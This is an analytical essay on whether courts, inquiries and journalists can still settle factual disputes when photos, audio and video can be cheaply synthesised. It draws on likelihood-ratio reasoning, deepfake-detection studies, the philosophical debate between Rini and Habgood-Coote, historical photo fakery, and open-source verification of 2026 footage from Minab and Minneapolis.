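# Can trusted institutions still settle factual disputes once any evidence can be synthesised?

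## How factual disputes are settled and what cheap fakes change

A factual dispute is a disagreement about what happened, such as who fired first, whether money changed hands, or whether a minister said the words a newspaper printed. Societies leave many of these disputes to bodies whose job is to decide them. Courts rule on crimes and lawsuits, and official inquiries make findings on disasters and abuses of power. News agencies decide each day which reports they will stand behind. Fact-checkers, which are newer, publish verdicts on claims already circulating.

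Courts, inquiries and news agencies settle factual disputes using testimony and recorded evidence. Testimony is a person's account of what happened, and anyone who believes it relies on the speaker's word. Recorded evidence means photographs, audio, video and documents offered as proof of an event. In a trial, witnesses testify and are questioned, the parties present their recordings and documents, and a judge or jury weighs all the evidence and rules. An inquiry works similarly, but has more time and no defendant. A news agency may do this in an afternoon by telephone. Each body also needs a default for when the evidence is inconclusive. A criminal court acquits, an editor holds the story, and an inquiry can report that it does not know.

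### When a dispute counts as settled

People who say that a ruling settled a matter may mean that the ruling is correct, that most people accept it, or that people act on it even if they doubt it. A ruling can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others. On 30 January 1972 British paratroopers shot dead thirteen people at a civil rights march in Derry, Northern Ireland. A tribunal under Lord Widgery, the Lord Chief Justice, reported within three months and largely cleared the soldiers. The British state acted on that report for a generation, but much of Derry never accepted it. The report was also wrong. The Saville Inquiry, which the government set up in 1998, concluded in 2010 that nothing the victims did had justified the shooting, and the prime minister apologised in Parliament.

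Cheap fakes affect each meaning of "settled" differently. Correctness suffers if an institution relies on recordings and cannot tell which are fabricated. Acceptance can fail even when the institution is right, because the losing side can dismiss any footage as machine-made, an advantage known as the liar's dividend. Action is affected least. Bailiffs collect a debt whether or not the debtor believes the judge, although a state that has to enforce every ruling on a disbelieving public has other problems.

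### What a recording is worth

How far a recording ought to move an impartial person has an exact answer, at least on paper. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how much more probable that evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability for revising beliefs, multiplies the odds before the evidence by this ratio:

odds after = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

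In an imagined case, a clip appears online that shows a minister accepting a bribe. Before it appeared, a careful observer thought the bribe as likely as not, which is odds of 1 to 1. Most bribes happen out of sight, so the assumed probability that a clip would exist if the bribe took place is 0.4. If the bribe did not take place, someone would have had to stage or forge the scene, which used to be hard, so the assumed probability of a clip is 0.01. The likelihood ratio is 0.4/0.01 = 40, which raises the odds to 40 to 1 and the observer's belief in the bribe to 40/41, or 97.6%.

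Now suppose fakes become cheap to make, so that a clip would turn up with probability 0.2 even if the minister were innocent. The ratio drops to 2 and belief in the minister's guilt reaches only 66.7%. The clip is the same and nobody has found anything wrong with it, but it is weaker evidence because it could so easily exist without a bribe. A civil court, which decides on the balance of probabilities, might still find against the minister, but a criminal court should not convict.

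The loss is worse when people start far apart, because strong evidence can bring them to the same conclusion and weaker evidence may not. Suppose the minister's supporters put the chance of a bribe at 10% and the minister's opponents put it at 90%. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 40 moves the supporters to 81.6% and the opponents to 99.7%, so both camps now think the minister is probably guilty. With a ratio of 2, the supporters reach only 18.2% and the opponents 94.7%, so the two camps still disagree.

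A body that examines the clip can repair much of this. If it vouches for 90% of real clips and 5% of fakes, its approval has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 ÷ 0.05 = 18. That turns odds of 2 to 1 into 36 to 1 and brings the careful observer's belief back to 97.3%. A refusal would instead lower belief from 66.7% to about 17%. But if the body vouches for everything, its approval is equally likely for real clips and fakes, so the ratio is 1 and belief stays at 66.7%, however eminent the body is.

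The inputs are invented, and the calculation assumes that every clip of a guilty minister is real, although enemies might forge one of those too. This makes the figures less exact but does not change their order. In the model, a vouching body's value depends more on rejecting fakes than on approving real clips. If it became too cautious and approved only 45% of real clips, its approval would still raise an observer's confidence to 94.7%. If it became careless and approved half the fakes, the figure would be 78.3%. A government that publishes altered footage as genuine raises its own rate of approving fakes above the assumed 5%, and the public may be unable to tell by how much.

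### What people can fake, and who notices

How far forgers have moved the 0.01 in practice depends on their tools. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys the image generators available up to 1 October 2026. A user describes a scene in ordinary words and corrects the image over several turns. The generators now produce legible text in many languages, so users can make notices, invoices and screenshots the same way. In tests the review cites, Chinese journalists used this method to swap names, portraits and dates on images of identity documents. Google's Nano Banana Pro accepts up to fourteen reference images and can keep five characters consistent from picture to picture, so one person can make a whole set of photographs that seem to corroborate one another.

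Video can now be synthesised too. Google's *Introducing Gemini Omni* describes a tool that generates clips with the user's own face and voice. Google held back the feature for altering speech in edited video, and it puts an imperceptible watermark in everything the tool makes. Controls like these do not cover models that anyone can download and run at home. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) used three such models to produce five-second clips of people speaking to camera. Generation took between 3 and 33 minutes on a single data-centre chip.

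Volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, then watched muted clips. They caught 52.6% of the generated clips and recognised 76.0% of the real ones. When one of the downloadable models generated clips from the first frame of a genuine video, the volunteers caught 25.2% of them. They called real videos fake at almost the same rate, so they could not tell that model's clips from real ones by eye.

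People judge still photographs no better. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, tested 136 lay people on pictures typical of consumer and insurance disputes, such as dented cars, spoiled food and receipts. Accuracy was 64.8% overall and no better than chance on images from the two strongest generators, and participants rejected 51.3% of the genuine receipts. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, found an average accuracy of 54% among 165 players of a web game with portraits, though he had hand-picked the most convincing fakes. In the largest study of voices, *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) collected 35,532 judgements on 138 speech systems. Their listeners did about as well on fakes as players of the same game had in 2021, but their accuracy on real speech was lower, at 64.1% compared with 72.7%.

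The bribe calculation shows how to interpret such figures together. An ordinary viewer's judgement that a clip looks real has a likelihood ratio equal to the share of genuine items people recognise divided by the share of fakes they mistake for genuine.

| Material | Study | Fakes caught | Genuine items recognised | Likelihood ratio of "it looks real" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking videos, muted | Shykula and colleagues | 52.6% | 76.0% | 1.6 |
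| Photographs for disputes | Tan and colleagues | 65.4% | 64.2% | 1.9 |
| Voices | Müller and Choong | 71.2% | 64.1% | 2.2 |
| Portraits | Pavão | 51.8% | 55.8% | 1.2 |

The imagined body scored 18. A volunteer who watched the bribe clip and pronounced it real would lift belief from 66.7% to about 76%.

AI-generated images have become harder for people to spot. US adults identified pictures from early versions of the Midjourney generator about 71% of the time, but pictures from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time, according to Das, in *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, for the research group Epoch AI. Listeners can also mistake a cloned voice for that of a particular person. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) cites an experiment in which listeners took a clone for the real speaker around 80% of the time.

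Training may help people spot generated images. Researchers at the Australian National University taught people six features to look for in generated faces, and some reached near-perfect accuracy (Yildirim, 2026, *Scientists Think This Is the Best Way to Detect AI Slop Imagery*). On average, accuracy nearly doubled (Macdonald, 2026, *Six features can help you spot AI-generated faces*). However, the training covered only faces, and the makers of generators can remove the cues that viewers learn.

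Software detects fakes better than people or much worse, depending on how closely the fakes resemble those it was trained on. Müller and Choong's voice detector was right 94.5% of the time. On the speaking videos, nine published detectors, all trained on an older collection of face-swaps, scored between 44 and 70 on a scale where 100 means perfect separation of real from fake and 50 is chance. Retraining the best one on clips from one newer generator raised its score above 93 on three of four commercial systems, but left it at about 70 on the fourth. *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?* (2026) found that detectors with near-perfect laboratory scores also did much worse on clips from TikTok and YouTube.

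Detectors also flag real photographs as fake, which may be worse for a court than missing a fake. In *LAION-Mobile*, von Stryk and Keuper (2026) ran twelve detectors on about 9,000 ordinary smartphone photographs, nearly all from phones released before 2021. With their thresholds set on modern AI images, the detectors flagged between 17% and 91% of these photographs as fake. By contrast, the four general-purpose chatbots that Tan and colleagues tested never rejected a real photograph, but they caught on average 5.9% of the fakes from the hardest generator.

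The best result for software comes from *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026), which tested 36 tools on 100 deliberately difficult images. One commercial service, Neural Defend, was right on 96% of the images it ruled on. It passed one fake as real and wrongly flagged three of the 21 genuine pictures, so its "real" verdict had a likelihood ratio of about 67, far above the imagined body's 18. A second missed fake would have halved that ratio. The other four commercial services were right on between 41% and 85% of the images, with ratios from 1.3 to 5.5. A buyer could not have told from the marketing which services were accurate. A forger can also test a picture on a commercial detector before releasing it.

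### Hashes and signatures

Another approach ignores how a file looks and asks where it came from. It rests on two pieces of mathematics that are decades old.

A hash function is a public formula that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, but changing one pixel of a photograph gives an entirely different one. With a sound hash function, nobody knows a feasible way to construct a second file with the same string as the first. If an archivist records a video's hash on Monday, anyone who has the video on Friday can recompute the hash and check whether the file has changed. The hash does not show who recorded it or when.

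Cryptographic keys help show who signed a file. A computer generates two large, mathematically linked numbers, a private key, which the owner keeps secret, and a public key, which the owner publishes. Working out the private key from the public one would take an ordinary computer impossibly long. To sign a video, a news agency's software combines the video's hash with the agency's private key to produce a digital signature, a code that travels with the file. Anyone can then check the file and signature using the public key. The check succeeds only if somebody with the private key signed exactly this file, so an edited copy fails.

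Signing protects strongly against tampering and impersonation, but it leaves gaps. A thief who copies the private key can sign as the agency. Someone also has to vouch that the published key is the agency's. The check covers only the file, so a signed video of a staged scene passes. As Wu and colleagues stress, a record of how someone made a file does not establish that the event took place. An accurate label of origin can also accompany a false claim. Chinese authorities detained a person who had published a fabricated video of a bridge collapse in Chongqing, although the post carried a label saying that AI had generated it. In the case of the bribe clip, the reliability of a signature depends on how consistently the signer refuses to sign fakes.

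The argument over synthetic evidence, meaning recorded evidence generated or altered with AI so that it appears to document an event, is mostly about who or what can vouch for a recording. The most pessimistic view is that nothing fully can. On this view, the chance that a recording might surface used to keep speakers honest, and that check on liars disappears once anyone can fabricate one. Others reply that no recording ever proved much without a trusted person to say where it came from, and that such people can carry on as before. Supporters of cryptography hope to rely on digital signatures that are created inside the camera and stay with the file. Another group distrusts appointed authorities of any kind and would rely instead on open processes in which anyone may submit evidence and check the reasoning.

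## The view that fakes remove a check on what people say

The pessimistic view of synthetic evidence concerns testimony as much as recordings. A minister who thinks someone may have recorded a meeting has a reason to describe it accurately, even if nobody did. The philosopher Regina Rini argued in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (2020) that recordings support honest speech in this way across public life. Deepfakes, synthetic audio or video of people saying or doing things they did not, would take that support away.

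### Recordings as a backstop for testimony

Rini first explains why it is reasonable to believe other people. Anyone who reports an event implies that they are sincere and know what they are talking about. People who often turn out to be insincere or mistaken get a reputation as liars or idiots, and fear of that reputation restrains even the unscrupulous. Listeners can therefore believe a credible person unless they have evidence against the claim or the speaker.

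Recordings strengthen this arrangement partly by correcting false testimony. In 1974 President Nixon denied for months that he had known in advance of the Watergate cover-up. He then had to hand over a tape from June 1972 on which he ordered the CIA to interfere in the FBI's inquiry. His closest defenders turned against him, and he resigned within weeks. In 2018 Junichi Fukuda, a senior official in Japan's finance ministry, denied sexually harassing a reporter, who then released a recording from her phone. Fukuda said he could not tell whether the voice was his, but he left office soon afterwards.

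Rini thinks deterrence matters more than correction. After Donald Trump fired the FBI director James Comey in 2017, Comey gave a damaging account of why, and Trump tweeted that Comey had better hope there were no "tapes" of their conversations. Trump never produced any. Many observers took this as support for Comey, who knew about Nixon's secret recording system and so had a strong reason to be accurate. Rini calls correction and deterrence together an epistemic backstop. She has no measurements of the deterrent effect, but she suspects people lie less about public events than they did before recording became common. The size of the loss she predicts depends on that suspicion.

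A recording can check testimony only if it is a different kind of evidence. Rini once saw an 1857 painting of a ruined temple in Sicily that looked wrong to her, and a photograph later confirmed that the painter had invented the viewing angle. Viewers of a painting depend on the painter's honesty and skill, much as listeners depend on a speaker's. But a camera records what is in front of it whatever the photographer thinks. *Deepfakes*, Cavedon-Taylor's survey of the philosophical literature, quotes Richard Moran's point that a picture keeps all its value as evidence even if we learn that the photographer is not offering it as a true record.

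Deepfakes threaten this difference through what Rini calls backstop crises, public controversies in which a recording seems to settle a matter and someone then plausibly dismisses it as fake. She imagines a tape from late in the 2020 US presidential campaign on which Trump appears to collude with Russian intelligence, and which he insists is fabricated. Rini is no admirer of Trump, but she would have seriously doubted the tape because so many people had a motive to fake one. After a few such episodes, she argues, the public would treat recordings like paintings, "only as reliable as the reputation of their creator". A recording would then be no better than another person's testimony for correcting what people say. Speakers would notice, and some would become less careful. Listeners would then have less reason to trust strangers' accounts of public events, including events that nobody filmed.

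One objection is that people have known for decades that photographs can be faked, and testimony has survived. Stalin, for example, had retouchers remove disgraced comrades from pictures. Rini replies that video grips people more than photographs do, and that machine learning allows forgers to flood the public with contradictory clips until people give up judging them. Her most interesting reply is that video had been supporting trust in photographs, and nothing comparable supports trust in video. When a 2019 photograph seemed to show Joe Biden nibbling his wife's finger at a rally, a journalist looked for video of the moment.

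### How much a video tells a viewer

Don Fallis, a philosopher at Northeastern University, reached a similar conclusion using probability. People trust video partly because it used to be slow and expensive to fake, as Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019) explained, and Fallis argues that it carries less information once faking is cheap. He takes his idea of information from Brian Skyrms, who studied signalling, including among animals. On this account, a signal carries the information that something is true if the signal is more likely when it is true than when it is false. A coral snake's red, yellow and black stripes carry the information that the snake is venomous. If harmless king snakes with similar stripes become more common, the stripes carry less of that information, although coral snakes have not changed.

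This is the likelihood ratio in other words. Skyrms also measures the quantity, in bits:

information in favour of an event = log₂ (probability of the event given the signal ÷ probability of the event before the signal)

Bayes' rule turns this into log₂ [L ÷ (pL + 1 − p)], where p is the probability beforehand and L is the likelihood ratio. In the imagined bribe case, where the observer started at 50%, a fall in the ratio from 40 to 2 cuts the information in the clip from 0.96 bits to 0.42. The clip would carry none if fakes turned up as often as genuine clips. For the minister's supporters, who started at 10% and most needed persuading, the same fall causes a larger loss, from 3.03 bits to 0.86.

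Fallis distinguishes two kinds of damage. Some viewers refuse to believe a genuine video and so miss a true belief. Others believe it, but with less justification than before. Philosophers have taken up the second kind because it can occur even when nobody believes anything false, a possibility that *Real Fakes* examines in detail. The title of *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos* refers to an old thought experiment in which a driver in a district full of barn façades correctly identifies a real barn, but only by luck.

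Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and Political Misinformation in U.S. Elections*, objects that Fallis lumps all deepfakes together. A documentary with a synthetic Franklin Roosevelt, openly presented as a reconstruction, does not damage anyone's knowledge of Roosevelt, however many copies circulate. Deepfakes of an obscure Moldovan actor also do not affect a viewer in London who will never look for that actor. Both examples seem right, but they limit the argument without refuting it. The formula depends on how often a false clip of the relevant kind would appear as proof. That rate may be high for anonymous uploads about a candidate in election week and close to zero for a speech on live television in front of a full hall.

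When people are less likely to believe genuine clips, the deterrent Rini describes also weakens. Speakers who can dismiss any recording as a deepfake have less to fear from being recorded, and she expects this to slowly erode the norms of sincere and competent testimony. She does not estimate the size of the effect.

A simple model gives an idea of the size of the effect. Suppose a minister who is thinking of lying expects a genuine recording to surface with probability 0.4, and would lose up to 100 units of reputation, in proportion to how strongly the public then believes the recording. The expected loss is about 39 units if belief would reach 97.6%, and about 27 if it would reach only 66.7%. A lie worth 30 units to the minister is therefore worth telling only in the second case. A lie worth 10 units is not worth telling in either case, so the general breakdown of honesty that Rini fears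 would need belief in genuine clips to fall much further. If the public also hears the verdict of the imagined vouching body, the expected loss rises to about 36 units, and the lie worth 30 is again not worth telling.

### The origin of the liar's dividend

The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron (2018) coined the term "liar's dividend" in *Deep Fakes*. They reasoned that as people learn how convincing fakes can be, some people incriminated by genuine recordings will call the recordings fake, and a sceptical audience will be more likely to believe them. On this account, the dividend grows as public education about deepfakes succeeds, so warning people about fakes would help liars. Experimenters have since tested this forecast.

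The bribe case shows roughly how much fakes could help a guilty minister. Once fakes are common, an observer who sees a genuine clip puts the probability of guilt at 66.7% instead of 97.6%, a drop of 31 percentage points. The minister's denial doesn't change this estimate, since guilty and innocent ministers would both issue one. An innocent minister facing a forgery rightly benefits from the same drop, so doubt is justified when it keeps pace with the real number of forgeries. The harm Chesney and Citron describe is greatest if warnings make people overestimate that number. An observer who came to think a clip just as likely to appear without a bribe as with one would stay at 50% after seeing it, even if forgeries were rare.

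Recent restatements of this view focus on the burden of answering a denial. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026) points out that it is cheaper to generate a fake than to authenticate a recording thoroughly. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) applies the idea to the International Criminal Court, where a commander shown a video of an unlawful order may say that someone cloned the audio. This claim can help the commander even if the judges don't believe it and reach the right verdict. It may delay the trial, force the parties into an expensive dispute between experts, reduce the weight of the video, or give the commander's supporters something to repeat.

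### Doubt without deception

Rini's argument depends on people doubting genuine recordings and having no easy way to resolve the doubt, which can happen even if nobody is fooled. In an experiment Sorell describes, Vaccari and Chadwick measured deception and doubt separately. They showed 2,005 people versions of a deepfake in which Barack Obama appears to insult Trump, then asked whether Obama had ever done so. Only about 15% of those who saw a four-second clip said yes, but more than 35% said they did not know, compared with 27.5% of those whose version explained the trick. So the clip produced more uncertainty than false belief. However, the clip was fake, and Rini's concern is doubt about genuine recordings. Müller and Choong's finding that listeners have become worse at recognising real speech since 2021 is more relevant, although their listeners were playing a game in which they expected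 fakes.

*Deepfakes at Face Value* (2026) restates the backstop argument in its strong form, including the claim that recordings discourage dishonesty. Sorell doubts that they generally do. In his example, Adam leaves a voicemail saying he is working late when he is in a bar. If he is calling a casual acquaintance, being recorded hardly restrains him. If a security camera films him walking drunk to his car and the police then stop him, he may well tell the truth, but mainly because of what the police can do to him. Sorell concludes that recordings back up disputed testimony but have little influence on everyday talk. He is probably right, which makes Rini's "norms" sound too grand. But courts and inquiries deal almost entirely in disputed testimony, so the narrower claim still applies to them.

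He is also right that Nixon is a difficult precedent. In 1974 most Americans followed a few news sources that broadly agreed on the facts. A similar tape today would reach audiences split between partisan outlets, some of which would explain it away without needing to mention AI. Part of the decline that pessimists attribute to deepfakes would have happened anyway.

Some philosophers reply that deepfakes may cause their own demise, an argument Cavedon-Taylor finds in several papers. Forgers have less to gain once viewers stop believing clips from unknown sources. But those viewers will also ignore genuine clips from unknown sources, including most of the surprise recordings that made Rini's backstop work.

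### Events that many people filmed

The argument is much weaker for events in front of a crowd. In 2016 a reporter accused Trump's campaign manager, Corey Lewandowski, of grabbing her arm. The campaign said that none of the more than 100 reporters and cameras present had captured it, but journalists then found two videos from different angles that had. Even individually weak clips can be strong evidence together if they come from unconnected people, because their likelihood ratios multiply. Six independent clips with a ratio of 2 each have a combined ratio of 64, higher than the single old clip's 40.

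The six clips corroborate one another only if they are independent. If one forger could have made them all, they are little better as evidence than one. Rini expected this problem in 2020, when forging a second angle overnight still sounded like a conspiracy theory. Image generators that keep several characters consistent from picture to picture have since brought it closer. Investigators can still establish independence by finding the people who filmed the clips and asking where they stood and what they saw, but the clips then depend on testimony.

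Private events have no such remedy. The Fukuda recording, for example, came from one phone in one interview. Sorell notes that viewers expect undercover recordings to be muffled and badly framed, and may take poor quality as a sign that a recording is genuine. This also helps forgers, because a muffled fake doesn't have to be very well made.

### Footage the public cannot check

A court may watch a video in closed session, and an inquiry may rely on footage that a government refuses to release. The public then has only the institution's testimony about what the footage shows, and Rini's argument applies to that testimony too. Such institutions used to be careful partly because the footage might one day come out and contradict them. If it comes out now, they can call it a fabrication. A dishonest government can also show judges fabricated footage in private, where no outsider will examine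 it. The public never learns which recordings an institution wrongly accepted, so it cannot tell an institution that accepts 5% of fakes from one that accepts half.

Losing this check would harm some people more than others. Rini notes that smartphone videos of police violence have allowed Black Americans to confront a public that would not have taken their word. If such a video counts only as testimony, the dispute is again one person's word against a police department's, and people who usually believe the police will continue to believe them.

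Some of Rini's critics welcomed the prospect of people giving up their reliance on recordings, which skilled forgers could always fake. She answers that even if they are right, the change will be painful, because nobody alive remembers how to judge public events without recordings, and nineteenth-century habits may not suit instant global communication. Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse*, thinks this view greatly overstates the danger, because trust in recordings has always rested on social norms.

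## The view that recordings always depended on trusted people

Habgood-Coote, a philosopher at the University of Leeds, rejects the story that journalists and academics have told about deepfakes since 2018, in which deepfakes will wreck the ways people find things out, nothing like them has happened before, and the remedy is better technology. He still thinks deepfakes can do harm. He sees them as a breach of the rules that people who make and publish recordings ought to follow, and points out that societies have coped with widespread breaches before.

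### Relying on a practice

Rini holds that watching a video used to be close to seeing the event oneself, without having to rely on anyone's honesty. Habgood-Coote argues that viewers always depended on other people. He draws on Sandy Goldberg, a philosopher who studies how people learn from instruments. Someone reading a thermometer takes nobody's word for the temperature, but the accuracy of the reading depends on the work of the people who designed, built and maintained the instrument. Goldberg calls this diffuse dependence, because the user relies on a whole practice and its rules rather than on any one speaker. Someone who thinks "I would have heard about that by now" depends on newspapers, broadcasters and gossip in the same way.

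Until the 1980s manufacturers balanced colour film for white skin, and photographs often hid the faces of darker-skinned people in artificial shadow. Dominic Lopes, a philosopher of art, argued that trust in news photographs survived digital editing, which made altering them easy, because newsrooms and forensic laboratories treat manipulation as unprofessional and punish it.

On this account, a deceptive deepfake makes video less reliable to some degree, as misleading edits, slowed-down footage and old clips with new captions already did. Viewers can still learn from video as long as the rule-breaking is not catastrophic. Habgood-Coote argues that anyone who thinks deepfakes have passed that point would have to distrust recordings from every period. He also doubts Rini's premise that only something other than testimony can keep testimony honest. If people's accounts can be checked against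 one another, losing recordings as an independent check would be less disastrous.

This argument is persuasive against the idea that fakes change the kind of knowledge a video gives. It is weaker against Fallis, who claimed only that video now carries less information. Habgood-Coote treats that as the milder diagnosis, but in the bribe example the loss of information was enough to change the verdict from conviction to acquittal.

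### How earlier fakes came to light

In 1869 a New York court heard the case of William Mumler, who sold portraits that appeared to show a dead relative behind the sitter. The mayor had sent a city marshal, Joseph Tooker, to sit for Mumler under a false name, and Tooker did not recognise the ghost that was supposed to be his father-in-law. Other photographers explained to the court how to produce such a figure, for example by exposing the same plate twice. The showman P. T. Barnum brought a picture of himself with the ghost of Abraham Lincoln, which a photographer had faked for him. The magistrate suspected fraud but discharged Mumler for lack of proof. On 4 May the New York World asked, "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?"

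Other fakes lasted much longer. Film-makers covering the Spanish-American War of 1898 staged cavalry charges and shot sea battles with toy boats. Albert Smith, who made one of the battles, revealed the trick in a 1952 memoir. After the French army crushed the Paris Commune in 1871, the photographer Eugène Appert sold pictures of the revolutionaries' atrocities. He had made them by posing actors and pasting communards' heads onto their bodies. A historian writing in the 1930s still took them for real photographs of staged scenes.

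American newspapers of the period routinely altered pictures, and in 1898 the editor of a photography magazine summed up the trade as "Everybody 'fakes'". According to the historian Andie Tucher, on whom Habgood-Coote relies, reporters had often added invented colour to their stories, but by the late 1890s they were presenting themselves as people who reproduced facts. "Fake" had changed from a neutral name for a technique into an insult. News photographers took up the same commitment and used the same insult against colleagues who manipulated pictures. Manipulation now broke a rule, but it continued, and the New York Evening Graphic was still printing pasted-up scenes from current scandals in the 1920s.

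Reuters enforced the rule in August 2006, after an American blogger, Charles Johnson, noticed that the smoke in one of its photographs of Beirut repeated itself, as it does when someone copies one patch of an image over another. The agency stopped working with the photographer, Adnan Hajj, and withdrew all 920 of his pictures from sale. Hajj denied any intent to deceive.

Cardiff University's *Deepfakes and the History of Faked Photography* (2023) treats the newspapers of the 1880s and 1890s as the best historical test of the pessimists' prediction. That prediction implies that American readers should have stopped trusting news photographs altogether, but instead photographers argued among themselves and settled on rules. The comparison is good, but nobody polled those readers, and the rules took decades to settle. The sanctions also worked because photographers like Hajj could be identified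 and could lose clients, unlike people who post from anonymous accounts.

Habgood-Coote would like "deepfake" to become an insult, as "fake" did. He also suggests making deepfake pornography unprofitable, closing the forums where people trade it and removing free deepfake tools from the web. Removing the tools is less practical now that anyone can run a capable video generator at home. His description of deepfakes as mostly unconvincing is also out of date, though it was fair in 2022, when a fake video of President Zelensky showed his head off-centre on his neck.

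### An inquiry in place of a tape

Gavin Wilde, who once worked on Russia at the US National Security Council, named the continuity view's remedy in *Pyrite or Panic?* (Wilde, 2025), which argues for improved "institutional, rather than digital, backstops". In a podcast interview, *Rethinking Deepfake Response with Gavin Wilde* (Sherman, Wilde and Patja, 2025), he placed the present worry in the context of centuries of fakery and discussed what deepfakes did and did not do in the 2024 elections.

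The phrase reverses Rini's argument. Even without a tape, a minister would be careful because an inquiry could summon everyone in the room, question them separately and punish anyone who lied. This deterrent is older than the tape recorder, but it is slow and needs an honest inquiry, which the people of Derry did not get in 1972. According to an essay in Tech Policy Press, the backstop does depend on the legitimacy of institutions, and that legitimacy is eroding. A certificate of authenticity won't persuade citizens who distrust whoever issued it.

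### Checking a missile video

Open-source investigators, who work from public images and records, have made checking footage a routine that outsiders can follow. Early in the 2026 war with Iran, a strike hit a girls' school in the southern town of Minab, and most of those killed were children. On 7 March, President Trump said that "it was done by Iran" and called Iranian munitions inaccurate. The next day, a video appeared of a missile coming down beside the school.

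Investigators first look for the original upload. In this case it came from Mehr, a semi-official Iranian news agency with an obvious interest in blaming the United States. Mehr would probably have published such a clip whether or not it was genuine, so its decision to publish was almost no evidence that the clip was real. The investigators therefore concentrated on details they could check against evidence Mehr did not control.

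They first checked where the clip was filmed. Researchers at Bellingcat, a group that specialises in this work, compared the trees, buildings, walls, power poles and cables in the clip with satellite images, according to PolitiFact. Reporters for NPR's *Video appears to show U.S. cruise missile striking Iranian school compound* (2026) separately traced the camera to a housing development under construction across the street. The sign at the entrance to a clinic also matched. The Associated Press also placed the clip near the school, according to The Times of Israel's *New clip further implicates US in deadly strike on Iran girls’ school*.

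The direction of a shadow depends on where the sun is, so investigators who know the place and date of a video can work out roughly what time it was filmed. Bellingcat's *Two Waves of Bombing* uses this method on several videos. It places one between 10:30 and 11:30, footage of the smouldering school at around the same time, and the famous clip from March between 13:30 and 14:30. The two ranges are at least two hours apart, so the order is fairly safe. The school had therefore been hit before the later wave of attacks, and the March clip shows a missile landing on the surrounding compound afterwards. Investigators can also compare the weather in a clip with records for the day.

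Bellingcat identified the missile as a Tomahawk, which only the United States is known to have used in the war. A specialist told NPR that it did not look like any known Iranian cruise missile. US Central Command declined to comment, citing its own investigation.

None of this rules out forgery completely. Geolocation establishes that the background is real, but a forger could have added a missile to genuine footage of the street. The case against the official account rests on the clip agreeing with the smoke, the timings and the other videos. Evidence from the site or from whoever filmed the clip would have helped most, but it was the hardest to get in a country at war. No independent agency had reached the site in March, and the person filming had good reasons not to speak to foreign reporters.

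In January 2026 Border Patrol agents in Minneapolis shot dead Alex Pretti, an intensive-care nurse, while bystanders filmed from several directions. Amanda Anderson, a video journalist at the Minnesota Star Tribune, synchronised the clips by matching the spikes that the gunshots left in each soundtrack, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. A forger who wanted to add another angle would have had to match those spikes. An audio analysis for ABC News' *A minute-by-minute timeline of the fatal shooting of Alex Pretti* counted ten shots in under five seconds. The footage shows that less than a second before the first shot, an agent left the struggle with a handgun that looked like Pretti's. Together the clips contradicted what members of the Trump administration had claimed about the shooting.

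CBS News' *Visual investigation, witness accounts of deadly Minneapolis shooting* presented verified videos alongside witness accounts. People who filmed an event can also hand over the original file. Witnesses can be wrong or lie, but a forger would have to supply a person whose account held up under questioning. The Star Tribune's journalists also left out what they could not confirm. Another federal officer had killed Renee Good in the city earlier that month, and they could follow him from clip to clip by his haircut. They did not report that he had left the scene because they lost sight of him for a few frames.

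### More fakes than checkers

A pessimist can admire this work and still think that it cannot last. Several organisations took days to check a few seconds of video from Minab, while a forger can generate another clip in minutes. As the ratio of fakes to real clips rises, approval becomes a less reliable sign that a clip is real. If the imagined body that approves 90% of real clips and 5% of fakes receives one fake for every real clip, 94.7% of the clips it approves are real. If it receives fifty fakes for every real clip, only 26.5% are real, although its staff are just as careful. To get back to 94.7%, they would have to cut the share of fakes they approve from one in 20 to one in 1,000.

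Checking a clip also requires genuine material to compare it with, and less of that material is available. Alison Killing of the Financial Times says in *The Future of Visual Investigations, If We Can’t Trust Our Eyes*, a set of interviews from the Columbia Journalism Review, that the wars in Gaza and Iran have produced far less usable footage than those in Syria and Ukraine. She thinks this is partly because people who commit abuses have learned what video can prove. The satellite company Planet Labs stopped releasing daily images of the Middle East in April 2026. In July, Google added an image generator to Google Earth, a standard tool for geolocation, but withdrew the generator after journalists protested.

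When investigators have nothing to compare a clip with, they rely on the absence of other reports. In November 2026 a clip seemed to show a damaged skyscraper in Riyadh after an attack by Yemen's Houthi movement. Lead Stories' *FAKE PIF Tower Video Does NOT Show Real Damage From Houthi Attack* (2026) called it fake because established outlets covering the attack had not carried it, and because two detection tools flagged it. The first reason is Goldberg's "I would have heard by now", and its strength depends on how well journalists cover the place. Suppose that established outlets would carry 95% of genuine clips of this kind and 5% of fakes. Their lack of coverage would then lower the probability that a clip is real from 50% to 5%. In a town that few journalists can reach, they might carry only 20% of genuine clips and still 5% of fakes, and the probability would fall only to 46%.

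Forgers can also fill gaps in a true record. An attack did destroy a Saudia airliner at Riyadh's airport on 8 October. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Missile Striking Saudia Airliner At Airport In Riyadh* (2026) reports that the genuine photographs showed only the aftermath, while the fake video showed the moment of impact. Henk van Ess, who trains journalists in verification, worries most about photographs that are 99% real, in which someone has changed only the badge on a soldier's uniform. Such a picture would pass every geolocation test.

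Giancarlo Fiorella, a researcher at Bellingcat, says the core methods still work, though AI adds to the workload and means investigators need more evidence before they publish. Malachy Browne, who directs visual investigations at the New York Times, is more pessimistic. In the Reuters Institute's *New York Times’ Malachy Browne on the future of visual investigations*, he expects verification to become "extremely challenging".

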